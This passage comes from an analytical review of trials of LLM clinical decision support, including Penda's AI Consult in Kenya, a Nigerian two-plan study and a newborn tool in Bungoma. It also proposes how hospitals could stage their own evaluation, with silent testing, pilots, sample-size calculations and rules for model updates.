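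The Penda data could suggest the opposite, since fewer of the first entries by clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert as the weeks passed. Korom and colleagues see this as learning, and some clinicians called AI Consult a "learning tool". However, the clinicians still had the tool, and some may have learned which words prevent an alert. Nobody tested how well they worked without it after using it.

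Loss of skill would probably take longer to appear than either study lasted. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes it as a gradual risk that comes from fewer chances to practise. The danger may be greatest for interns and newly qualified clinical officers, who could come to rely on the tool before they learn to build a differential themselves. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* similarly warns that learners may accept a fluent answer too early. Public hospitals train many of these clinicians, whose next post may be at a rural clinic without the tool.

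To keep practising diagnosis without the model, interns could present their own differential on the ward round before anyone opens the model's answer. The hospital could also measure clinicians' unaided diagnostic skill on the mornings when it switches the tool off to practise for outages. Senior clinicians could score notes written on those mornings soon after the launch and a year later, without knowing which period each note came from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% correct diagnoses, they would need notes for about 290 patients from each period. At five minutes per note, scoring would take about 48 hours, so several hospitals might want to share the work.

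## What trials with real patients have found

Better answers to vignettes don't necessarily lead to healthier patients, since many patients recover whatever the clinician writes. Three large studies have tested LLM advice during real consultations, all in private outpatient clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. Penda and OpenAI reported fewer clinical errors in Penda's Kenyan clinics, a randomised trial in the same clinic network found no significant benefit to patients, and researchers in Nigeria saw little improvement in health workers' plans.

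### Fewer errors in Penda's notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits, and the main results cover only visits from 1 March onward, after Penda had fixed the early faults and begun coaching.

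A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to prevent one error | Approximate error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
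| History | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For diagnosis, preventing one error in every 18.1 visits means preventing about 5.5 per 100 visits. If that is 16% of all diagnostic errors, the diagnostic error rate without the tool was about 35%.

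By this measure, Penda's clinicians made a treatment error in about half of visits even with the tool. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from a diagnostic research group at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high error rates and the non-standard way of measuring them may have inflated the benefit.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who scored the notes. The physicians did not know the study's purpose, which limits bias. They often disagreed, but random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have created the difference in this study.

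### Better notes or better care?

Suppose two clinicians each check a feverish child for a stiff neck, but only one writes "no neck stiffness" in the notes. A physician who reads only the notes will think that one clinician examined the child carefully and the other made a dangerous omission, although both children received the same care.

AI Consult could produce this difference because it prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes. Such gaps can also make treatment look like a mistake, for example when a clinician gives an injection because a child is vomiting but doesn't record the vomiting.

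The way notes are written may bias LLM scores even more than physicians' scores. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score the notes, they found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 12.7% fewer when physicians scored them. They suggest that clinicians had already adapted their notes to get better feedback from one LLM, which could also raise the scores from another.

The timing of the improvement is some evidence that care changed too. In the first month, notes written with the tool were about 100 characters longer than the others, and history errors were 17% less common. Treatment errors were only 4% less common, which could easily be chance. After coaching began, the difference in length grew slightly, to between 110 and 150 characters, while the reduction in treatment errors tripled. Longer notes alone would not readily explain the larger drop in treatment errors,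 although clinicians may also have learned which details to add.

Penda also called patients eight days after the visit, but reached fewer than 40%. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure. Patients given medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who want an antibiotic may be satisfied with one that does nothing, and may visit another clinic if they correctly receive none.

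Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. Five came from the group whose clinicians couldn't see the tool's alerts, and in three of these the hidden alerts might have prevented the problem if the clinician had seen them. One of these three patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died. Seven reports came from the group that used the tool. In three of them, clinicians had not seen or not acted on useful alerts, and in three more the tool missed the problem. Reviewers who know how a case ended can easily overestimate what an alert would have achieved, so these reports are more useful for identifying risks than for showing that the tool saves lives.

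### A trial that counted treatment failures

Four days after the Penda and OpenAI study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a cluster-randomised trial in the same network. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in June 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, so each officer's patients were assigned as a group instead of individually. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who stayed in the trial, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

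The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool. Two family physicians then independently judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements.

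This is a much better test of benefit to patients than a review of notes. The researchers lost contact with fewer than 1% of patients, but they lost more with the tool (61) than without it (29), which could matter a little because failures are so rare.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The crude odds ratio, which makes no adjustment for clinics or clinicians, is therefore slightly above 1:

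- Odds with the tool: 102 ÷ 4,591 = 0.0222
- Odds without the tool: 94 ÷ 4,560 = 0.0206
- Crude odds ratio: 0.0222 ÷ 0.0206 = 1.08

The odds of failure with the tool were 8% higher in the raw count but 23% lower after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer (published odds ratio 0.77).

### How an adjustment can reverse a result

An invented example with two clinics shows how both figures can be correct:

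| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 100 of 2,500 (4%) | 75 of 1,500 (5%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) | 35 of 3,500 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 120 of 5,000 (2.4%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from Clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the effect of this imbalance and gives an odds ratio of about 0.8.

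The real trial had large imbalances of this kind. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without, and Kawangware 329 with it and 24 without. If failures were more common at clinics where officers with the tool saw most of the patients, the crude figure would make the tool look worse than it was.

Agweyu and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate baseline risk for each clinic and each officer. Each officer either had the tool throughout or never had it, so the adjustment for officers, unlike the one for clinics, mainly limits the influence of any single officer. If one officer with the tool saw several hundred patients and had many failures, all of them would count against the tool in the crude figure, but the model would attribute some of them to that officer.

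The main paper doesn't list failures by clinic or by officer, so readers can't tell which adjustment caused the reversal. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial randomised 103 officers rather than the 9,000 patients. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is based on only 196 failures, about two per officer, which is little data for estimating each officer's baseline risk.

The confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 also includes no effect. The statistical model estimates five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw counts, however, show 1.5 more per 1,000. A second analysis favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but its model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes the agreement between clinics weaker evidence.

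NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This description omits that slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The tool is unlikely to halve treatment failures in clinics like Penda's, but a hospital can't conclude that it has no benefit or that it has the headline 23% benefit.

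The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Some control officers may also have used AI Consult during the earlier study and kept what they learned, which Agweyu and colleagues don't list as a limitation.

### Better documentation, similar prescriptions

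The physicians on the trial's panel also scored the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). The odds ratios for the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68) were similar.

For the common conditions that the researchers examined separately, however, what clinicians did hardly changed:

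| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a temperature of 38°C or more who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Young children assessed for acute malnutrition who received that diagnosis | 38% | 36% |
| Adults at risk of diabetes who had a test for it | 5.1% | 5.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the groups were small. But the diabetes figures show that a correct warning achieves little if nobody orders the test. About half of the adults in each group were at risk, and roughly 19 in 20 of those at risk were not tested.

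The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice that officers often followed only in part. Following all of it could have a larger effect.

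### Four cents for the model, fifteen saved on antibiotics

The model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), a net saving of about $0.11 per patient.

Agweyu and colleagues call this a positive signal but caution that the tool's costs beyond the model's fee could change the result. They also chose this analysis after the trial and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Since feverish patients received antibiotics about as often in both groups, some of the saving may come from cheaper drugs rather than fewer prescriptions.

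The saving would probably be smaller at a public hospital that buys cheap generic drugs. Penda's patients without the tool received antibiotics worth $3.85 on average, so the 15-cent saving was about 4%. If a hospital spends $1 per patient on antibiotics, a 4% saving would be 4 cents, just enough to pay for the model.

### What the trial can support about safety

The trial's abstract describes LLM assistance as "safe". Independent reviewers linked none of the study's 27 hospital admissions or 6 deaths to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital.

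Later in the paper, Agweyu and colleagues warn against taking the lack of a difference as proof that care with the tool is equally safe, because the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and they had not set in advance how much extra harm would be acceptable.

That caution is justified because the results don't rule out harm. The adjusted odds ratio for death or hospital admission was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds with the tool could be 70% lower or almost twice as high as without it. Even if the reviewers were right that the tool harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 1,600.

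The trial also excluded people who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, and those too impaired to consent. Many patients on a public ward would be in one of these groups. For a hospital board, "no safety signal in stable outpatients" would be a more accurate summary than "safe".

### Two plans for every patient in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study that did not rely on notes alone. It included 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025. The health workers were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often run rural public clinics.

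Each patient went through the same steps:

1. A health worker took the history, examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a second version.
3. An on-site physician, who had not seen either version, examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
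5. The physician compared the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order, with what they now knew about the patient.

The same health worker wrote both plans for each patient, so differences between clinics or clinicians could not distort the comparison as they did in the Kenyan trial. The health workers' plans had no effect on treatment, which protected patients but prevented the study from measuring effects on their health. At first, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan before the assisted one, so the researchers used physicians' ratings only from later visits, which left ratings for about 450 patients.

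Health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the first plans, and the share after the LLM's advice was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A needed diagnosis was missing from 43% of plans both before and after the advice. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but unhelpful tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. In half the cases, the physicians considered the two plans equally harmful or harmless.

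### The laboratory results

On-site physicians can be wrong too, so the test results are an important second check. The table shows how many patients each plan would have tested:

| Patients | Health worker alone | Health worker after LLM advice | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 560 without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 with a urinary tract infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
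| 339 without one | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| 49 with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

Across the three conditions, the health workers' plans would have tested 19 of the 79 affected patients before the LLM's advice and 20 after it. The advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so the result might differ in the rainy season.

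The one malaria case that disappeared from the plans was the result of a health worker's mistake. The LLM had advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

The physicians' plans would have tested only 16 of the 79. The physicians ordered far fewer unnecessary tests, but their results for anaemia were no better than the health workers'. Agreement with the physicians is therefore an imperfect measure of good care. The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, also show almost no gain, and this strengthens the case against a large benefit.

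### Reviewers who had not seen the patients

Three academic physicians from Kano then reviewed the plans of 59 patients, two reviewers per patient, without knowing which plans were LLM-assisted. They found errors in 63% of the first plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the assisted ones. In the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients, the error rate fell by less than 4 points, which could be due to chance.

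This suggests that reviewers who only read notes overrate the tool, but the physicians' different views on treating high blood pressure could also explain it. Much of the disagreement concerned patients whose high blood pressure was uncontrolled. The LLM often advised treating it, and the academic physicians, who had more training, expected a greater benefit from treatment than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. Or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take daily tablets.

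The academic physicians also had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, which is more than Penda's reviewers had. The researchers picked these 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The comparison shows that two groups of doctors can judge the same advice very differently, but the difference may not be the same size for ordinary patients.

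### Giving the model the physician's observations

The LLM could comment only on what the health worker had written. To test whether missing information caused the poor results, the researchers gave the LLM the physician's record of symptoms and examination findings along with the health worker's original plan, and asked for new advice. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's.

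When given the health workers' own observations, the LLM made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away and the rest had no clear effect.

The physicians' observations mainly improved advice about tests. For every 100 patients, the LLM made about 10 more test recommendations that agreed with the physician's plan and 7 fewer that conflicted with it. Advice about prescriptions barely changed. Across all types of advice, the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

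Missing information therefore explains some of the problem but not most of it. The physicians' notes may have been incomplete too, and a tool that disagrees with a physician isn't always wrong. But better history-taking alone is unlikely to make a tool like this reliable.

The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations but did little to filter out the worse ones. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all recommendations. This is further evidence that a clinician's final decision is a weak safeguard.

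### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mostly because the studies measured different things. In all three, physicians who judged written records preferred care with the LLM. The benefit was smaller or absent in test results, prescriptions or patients' health. This was clearest in the Kenyan trial, where the same clinicians wrote better notes but did not clearly prescribe better for the conditions that the researchers checked.

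Measures of patients' health have the opposite weakness, since they can miss real improvements. A tool could prevent thousands of errors without a detectable fall in treatment failures. Suppose the tool prevents 7.2 treatment errors per 100 visits, as Korom and colleagues report, and one error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within 14 days. The tool would then prevent only 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for the Kenyan trial to detect, so the two Penda studies could both be correct.

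Fourteen days may also be too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. A Penda clinician told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. The tool suggested checking his heart because his pulse was fast, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect and the boy had stayed well for two weeks, the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success.

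According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), researchers can link some outcomes clearly to an LLM, but deaths and other outcomes that matter more have many other causes. A hospital should ask for at least one measure of each kind of outcome, and give little weight to a supplier's study that reports only ratings of notes.

The quality of existing care is a less convincing explanation. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's regular audits and feedback left little room for improvement, and that weaker clinics might benefit more. But the physicians who scored Penda's notes found many errors. In Kano, physicians found errors in almost two-thirds of the first plans, yet there was still little improvement. A tool has more to correct where care is poor, but its advice may be wrong or staff may not follow it.

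These studies also used models weaker than those now available. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and the Nigerian clinics used an unnamed model available by early 2025. Stronger models might have helped most in Kano, where nearly half of the recommendations did not bring the plan closer to the physician's. A better model might have made less difference at Penda, because most of the red alerts were already appropriate and officers fully followed only a fifth of them.

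Research lags behind new models. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian study published in November 2026, used ChatGPT-3.5, which was already several generations old. The study evaluated health workers' answers to patients' questions, not patients' health.

### Evidence from public hospitals

Studies in hospitals are beginning to appear, but those found so far provide little evidence on whether patients recover. The Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues mainly measured consultation time and ratings by patients and specialists. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* describes a study at a Chinese stroke centre that randomly assigned consecutive patients to have a physician review their case with or without an LLM. Only 12 physicians took part, but the design shows that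 researchers can randomise hospital patients even in an emergency specialty.

The study whose setting is closest to a public hospital in a poor area took place in Bungoma, a rural county in western Kenya. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes AIFYA, a tablet tool that uses a version of GPT-4 with extra training. Nurses, clinical officers and doctors used it for newborns with problems such as sepsis, jaundice and premature birth. Each recommendation links to the relevant page of the national guidelines, and staff must accept, change or reject it before they continue.

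The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of newborns (532 or 550) and facilities (two, three or four). Its main table lists 532 newborns at three hospitals over ten months, or fewer than two a day in total. Staff completed 35% of sessions without an internet connection, so the tool was usable despite a common problem in public hospitals.

Two newborn specialists reviewed the advice for 118 cases. They rated 75% of it as correct, 15% as safe but incomplete and 10% as incorrect, meaning it could be unsafe or contradicted the guidelines. Yet 96% of the links pointed to an appropriate part of the guidelines, so a correct citation does not guarantee that the advice suits the patient. In 40 difficult cases involving drug doses or fluids, 4 recommendations were incorrect. Most of the disagreements concerned extremely premature babies, for whom a small mistake in a dose can be fatal.

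The odds that staff followed a checklist of essential newborn care rose by 5% a month. The study had no comparison group, so the tool, the two-day training, the coaching or something else could have caused this. The specialists also knew that the advice came from AI. The researchers had chosen cases with complete information, so advice based on ordinary records could be worse. The reviewers did not check whether staff followed the recommendations, and the published results don't include deaths, complications or length of stay.

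## How much evidence to require before each stage of use

None of the studies described so far shows that a language model improves the health of patients on a public ward, so a hospital that wants to use one will have to gather some of the evidence itself. It can limit the risk by involving more patients only after each test has gone well.

### Five stages and what should stop each one

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) divides the evaluation of medical AI into tests on past data, silent testing, early use with patients, comparative trials and monitoring after release. These five stages resemble the phases of drug development, and the table below adapts them to a hospital.

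| Stage | Question | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records: 120 random cases and 20 dangerous ones | Does the model diagnose this hospital's patients at least as well as the ward does? | It gives fewer unsafe answers than the ward and misses at most one of the 20 dangerous conditions | It gives more unsafe answers than the ward, and better records or instructions don't help |
| Silent testing: about 1,000 current admissions | Would the advice arrive in time, and could it change what happens to patients? | At least 95% of answers arrive before the decision they should inform, and some name treatable conditions that the ward missed | Answers often come too late, or would have helped almost nobody |
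| Supervised pilot: about 300 patients on one or two wards | Do staff use the advice safely? | Staff act on most of the important advice, and a senior clinician finds no pattern of harm | The tool contributes to serious harm that could happen again, or staff accept bad advice more readily than good |
| Randomised trial: thousands of patients, usually in several hospitals | Do patients do better? | Outcomes improve, and the results rule out an increase in deaths that the hospital defined in advance as unacceptable | An independent safety board finds more deaths or serious harm, or the benefit is too small to justify the cost |
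| Wider use: one ward after another | Does the benefit last on other wards and with later models? | Results stay close to those of the trial | Results get worse, or the hospital can no longer pay for checks |

These numbers and pass marks are suggestions. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose about a study but don't define how good a tool must be.

WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists a World Health Organization (WHO) framework for developers and researchers on generating evidence for AI medical devices. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers models that can handle images as well as text. PATH summarises WHO's ethics guidance as calling for oversight throughout a tool's life, including checks on data quality and monitoring after release. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of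 Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards. Where a government has set none, the hospital needs to write its own pass marks before it starts.

A hospital should carry out the first three stages itself even if a supplier has good results from elsewhere, because those stages depend on its own records, connection and staff. It doesn't have to run its own randomised trial if another hospital with similar patients, staff and tests has already run one.

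### Using silent testing to decide whether a trial is worthwhile

In silent testing, the tool runs on current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. This can reveal faults that tests on past records miss, such as answers that arrive after the ward round. It can also show whether the tool could save lives.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the silent test die. To cut mortality from 10% to 8%, the tool would have to prevent 20 of those deaths. Two senior clinicians could read the 100 files and count the cases in which the hidden advice would have led to better treatment in time. If they find only 5, the tool can't prevent 20 deaths even if staff follow all of its advice, so the hospital can skip the trial. If they find 40, the tool could reach the target only if staff acted on the advice and the treatment worked in at least half of those cases. Hindsight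 may inflate the count, so it is best treated as an upper limit.

If meningitis appears in the hidden output and nobody on the ward has considered it, someone has to tell the ward. A clinician from outside the team could read the tool's most serious diagnoses every day and phone the ward when one looks right. The hospital should log these calls because they are also evidence of what the tool could do.

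Silent testing can also show whether the model follows its instructions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, the researchers told the model to mention high blood pressure only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. Yet the sample response they published, for a patient with a joint problem, begins by advising that a reading of 163/107 be rechecked and managed, which may be good medicine but isn't what the clinic had asked for.

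In the same study, the model influenced only a practice plan, which suggests an intermediate step before patients depend on the advice. A hospital could copy this design cheaply on rounds that a consultant already leads. A junior doctor would write a plan, read the model's advice and revise the plan. The consultant would then examine the patient and decide on treatment as usual. About 100 patients would be enough to show whether the advice usually makes the junior doctors' plans better or worse.

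### A pilot in which the tool can still change

Vasey and colleagues wrote their guideline, known as DECIDE-AI, for the first small studies in which advice affects real patients. It draws on the views of 151 experts from 18 countries and lists 27 items that a study report should include. Hospitals will probably find these the most useful:

- how often staff agreed with the tool, and why they departed from its advice
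- every serious malfunction, with its cause and any effect on patients
- how users' performance changed as they gained experience
- every change to the system, with its date, the reason and what happened afterwards

The experts considered a comparison group optional at this stage, because a small study can't show whether patients benefit. They also dropped two proposed items that treated cost as a separate subject, so a hospital that follows only the checklist won't learn whether it can afford the tool.

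A pilot is the right time to change the wording of advice or the threshold for alerts. Vasey and colleagues see value in such changes if researchers make them safely and report them openly. Clinicians should use the final version for all of the last 100 patients in the pilot, since a trial would test that version.

Each kind of advice a model gives needs its own standard of evidence. PATH describes a study by Intelehealth, which works in telemedicine in India. Twenty clinicians worked on written cases with and without a model. Diagnostic accuracy was 12% higher with the model, but clinicians were better at recommending tests and referrals without it, apparently because some of its advice depended on services that rural India doesn't have. A hospital with similar results could keep the model's differential diagnosis and switch off its advice about tests.

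### How many patients a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. Here are two examples in which the tool prevents a fifth of bad outcomes:

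- Treatment failure in clinics falls from 2.0% to 1.6%: 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 17,300 per group
- Deaths in hospital fall from 10% to 8%: 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200 per group

These figures assume that researchers randomise each patient separately. A cluster-randomised trial like the Kenyan one needs more patients, because those treated by the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the trial needs 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89 times as many patients.

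| What the trial should show | Patients per group | With 90 patients per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 32,700 |
| Hospital deaths fall from 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 6,100 |
| Hospital deaths fall from 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 25,500 |
| Hospital deaths, at 10% without the tool, rise by less than 1 percentage point | 14,100 | 26,700 |

Bad outcomes are more common in hospitals than in clinics, so hospitals may be able to answer the question with far fewer patients, but only if the tool has a large effect. If a missed or late diagnosis contributes to 30 of every 100 deaths, a tool would have to prevent 20 of those 30 to cut mortality from 10% to 8%. That is a lot to expect when staff often ignore its advice. A fall to 9% is more plausible, but detecting it would take about four times as many patients.

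The last row shows that proving a tool is "no worse" than usual care takes about as many patients as proving a small benefit. A trial that finds no difference between 500 patients with the tool and 500 without it provides very little evidence that the tool is safe.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the Kenyan trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, with 9,000 patients. Its precision was limited, more likely because they had planned for such a large effect than because there were fewer failures than expected. They attribute the limited precision partly to fewer failures, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had assumed. PATH later asked two independent academics how large the trial would have to be to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. They said it would need more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend it.

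Adding patients doesn't help much if the number of clinicians stays the same. If outcomes among patients of the same clinician have a correlation of 0.01, the patients of the 51 clinicians in the Kenyan trial's control group could not provide more information than about 51 ÷ 0.01 = 5,100 independent patients, however long the trial ran. On that assumption, the trial could never have had 80% power to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

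Hospitals have a similar problem. Several doctors share each patient, so it is natural to assign whole wards. With 600 patients per ward and the same correlation, detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% would take about 38 wards in each group, far more than most hospitals have. Several hospitals could run the trial together, or one hospital could assign individual patients, for example by letting a second reader check a random half of the files each night. Assigning individual patients would take about 6,400 patients in total, or about six weeks of admissions at the invented hospital with 60,000 a year if everyone took part. But the same doctors would treat both groups and might apply what they learned from the advice to patients without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

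### What it means when nobody comes to harm

The limit given earlier for the Kenyan trial, about one harmed patient in 1,600, comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For the 4,693 patients who had the tool, 3 ÷ 4,693 is about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, about 38 patients would be harmed each year in a hospital with 60,000 annual admissions.

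| Patients without any harm from the tool | Harm could still affect up to |
|---|---|
| 300 (a pilot) | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 4,693 (the Kenyan trial) | 1 in 1,560 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The rule only works if reviewers would recognise every case of harm. Missed diagnoses are hard to recognise as harm because the patient's death may look like a result of the illness. The limit also applies only to patients like those in the trial, which leaves out many people on a public ward.

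### How far results from GPT-4o carry over

Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability", because newer models will probably reason better. The Nigerian study also used an old model, identified as GPT-4 in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025).

Findings about people probably carry over to newer models better than findings about the model tested. Busy clinicians will still skip alerts, notes will still have gaps, and treatment failure in outpatient clinics will still be rare. The share of dangerous answers could change a great deal, and it may not improve, because a more capable model might also write a more convincing explanation when it is wrong.

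It is also worth checking which model a trial tested. CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI, requires papers to state the model's version and any changes to it during the trial. Agweyu and colleagues followed this guideline and reported using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the model may have changed after the first few weeks.

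Vasey and colleagues note that changing a system in the middle of a comparative trial is questionable unless the protocol provides for it. A trial that lasts two years will probably outlive its model, so the protocol should cover updates. There are three reasonable ways to do this:

1. **Keep one version throughout.** This gives the clearest result, but the supplier has to promise to keep the version available, and it may be obsolete by the time the results appear.
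2. **Allow updates under fixed rules.** The new version must first pass the same test on past records as the old one, and then every ward with the tool switches on the same day. Patients without the tool continue to enrol, so each version has its own comparison group from the same months. The main result is an average across versions, and there may be too few patients to judge each one separately.
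3. **Add the new version as another group.** Researchers assign patients to the old version, the new version or usual care, and later drop the version that does worse. This shows whether the update helps, but it takes more patients.

The second option resembles what regulators call a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how a developer may update an AI system. PATH reports that 2023 guidance introduced the idea.

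After a trial, a hospital doesn't need to run another one for every new model. It could run the old and new versions on the same 300 current patient files and have clinicians read only the answers that differ in an important way. If 15% differ, clinicians would read 45 pairs. If the new version is about as safe or safer, a short period of supervised use should be enough. A change in the task, the users or the way advice is presented is a better reason for another trial, because it could change how staff behave.

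### Does waiting cost lives?

Bill Gates argued in Rwanda in July 2026 that Africa should have AI from the early stages of its development. He said that if things take their normal course, AI "will benefit a very narrow part of the world", and that tools that help overloaded health workers make decisions will save many lives (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). Penda Health makes a related argument in PATH's report, describing low- and middle-income countries as possible early and responsible adopters because they have many patients and urgently need support.

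Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who works on AI projects for health care, also believes that AI could improve primary care, but warns of "a premature celebration". In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu notes that the first Penda study drew wide attention for reporting a fall in errors, while a second study of the same tool gave a different result. Jeremy Farrar, WHO's chief scientist at the time, took a similar position in a statement quoted by Gavi, saying that generative AI could improve health care only if developers, regulators and users fully account for its risks.

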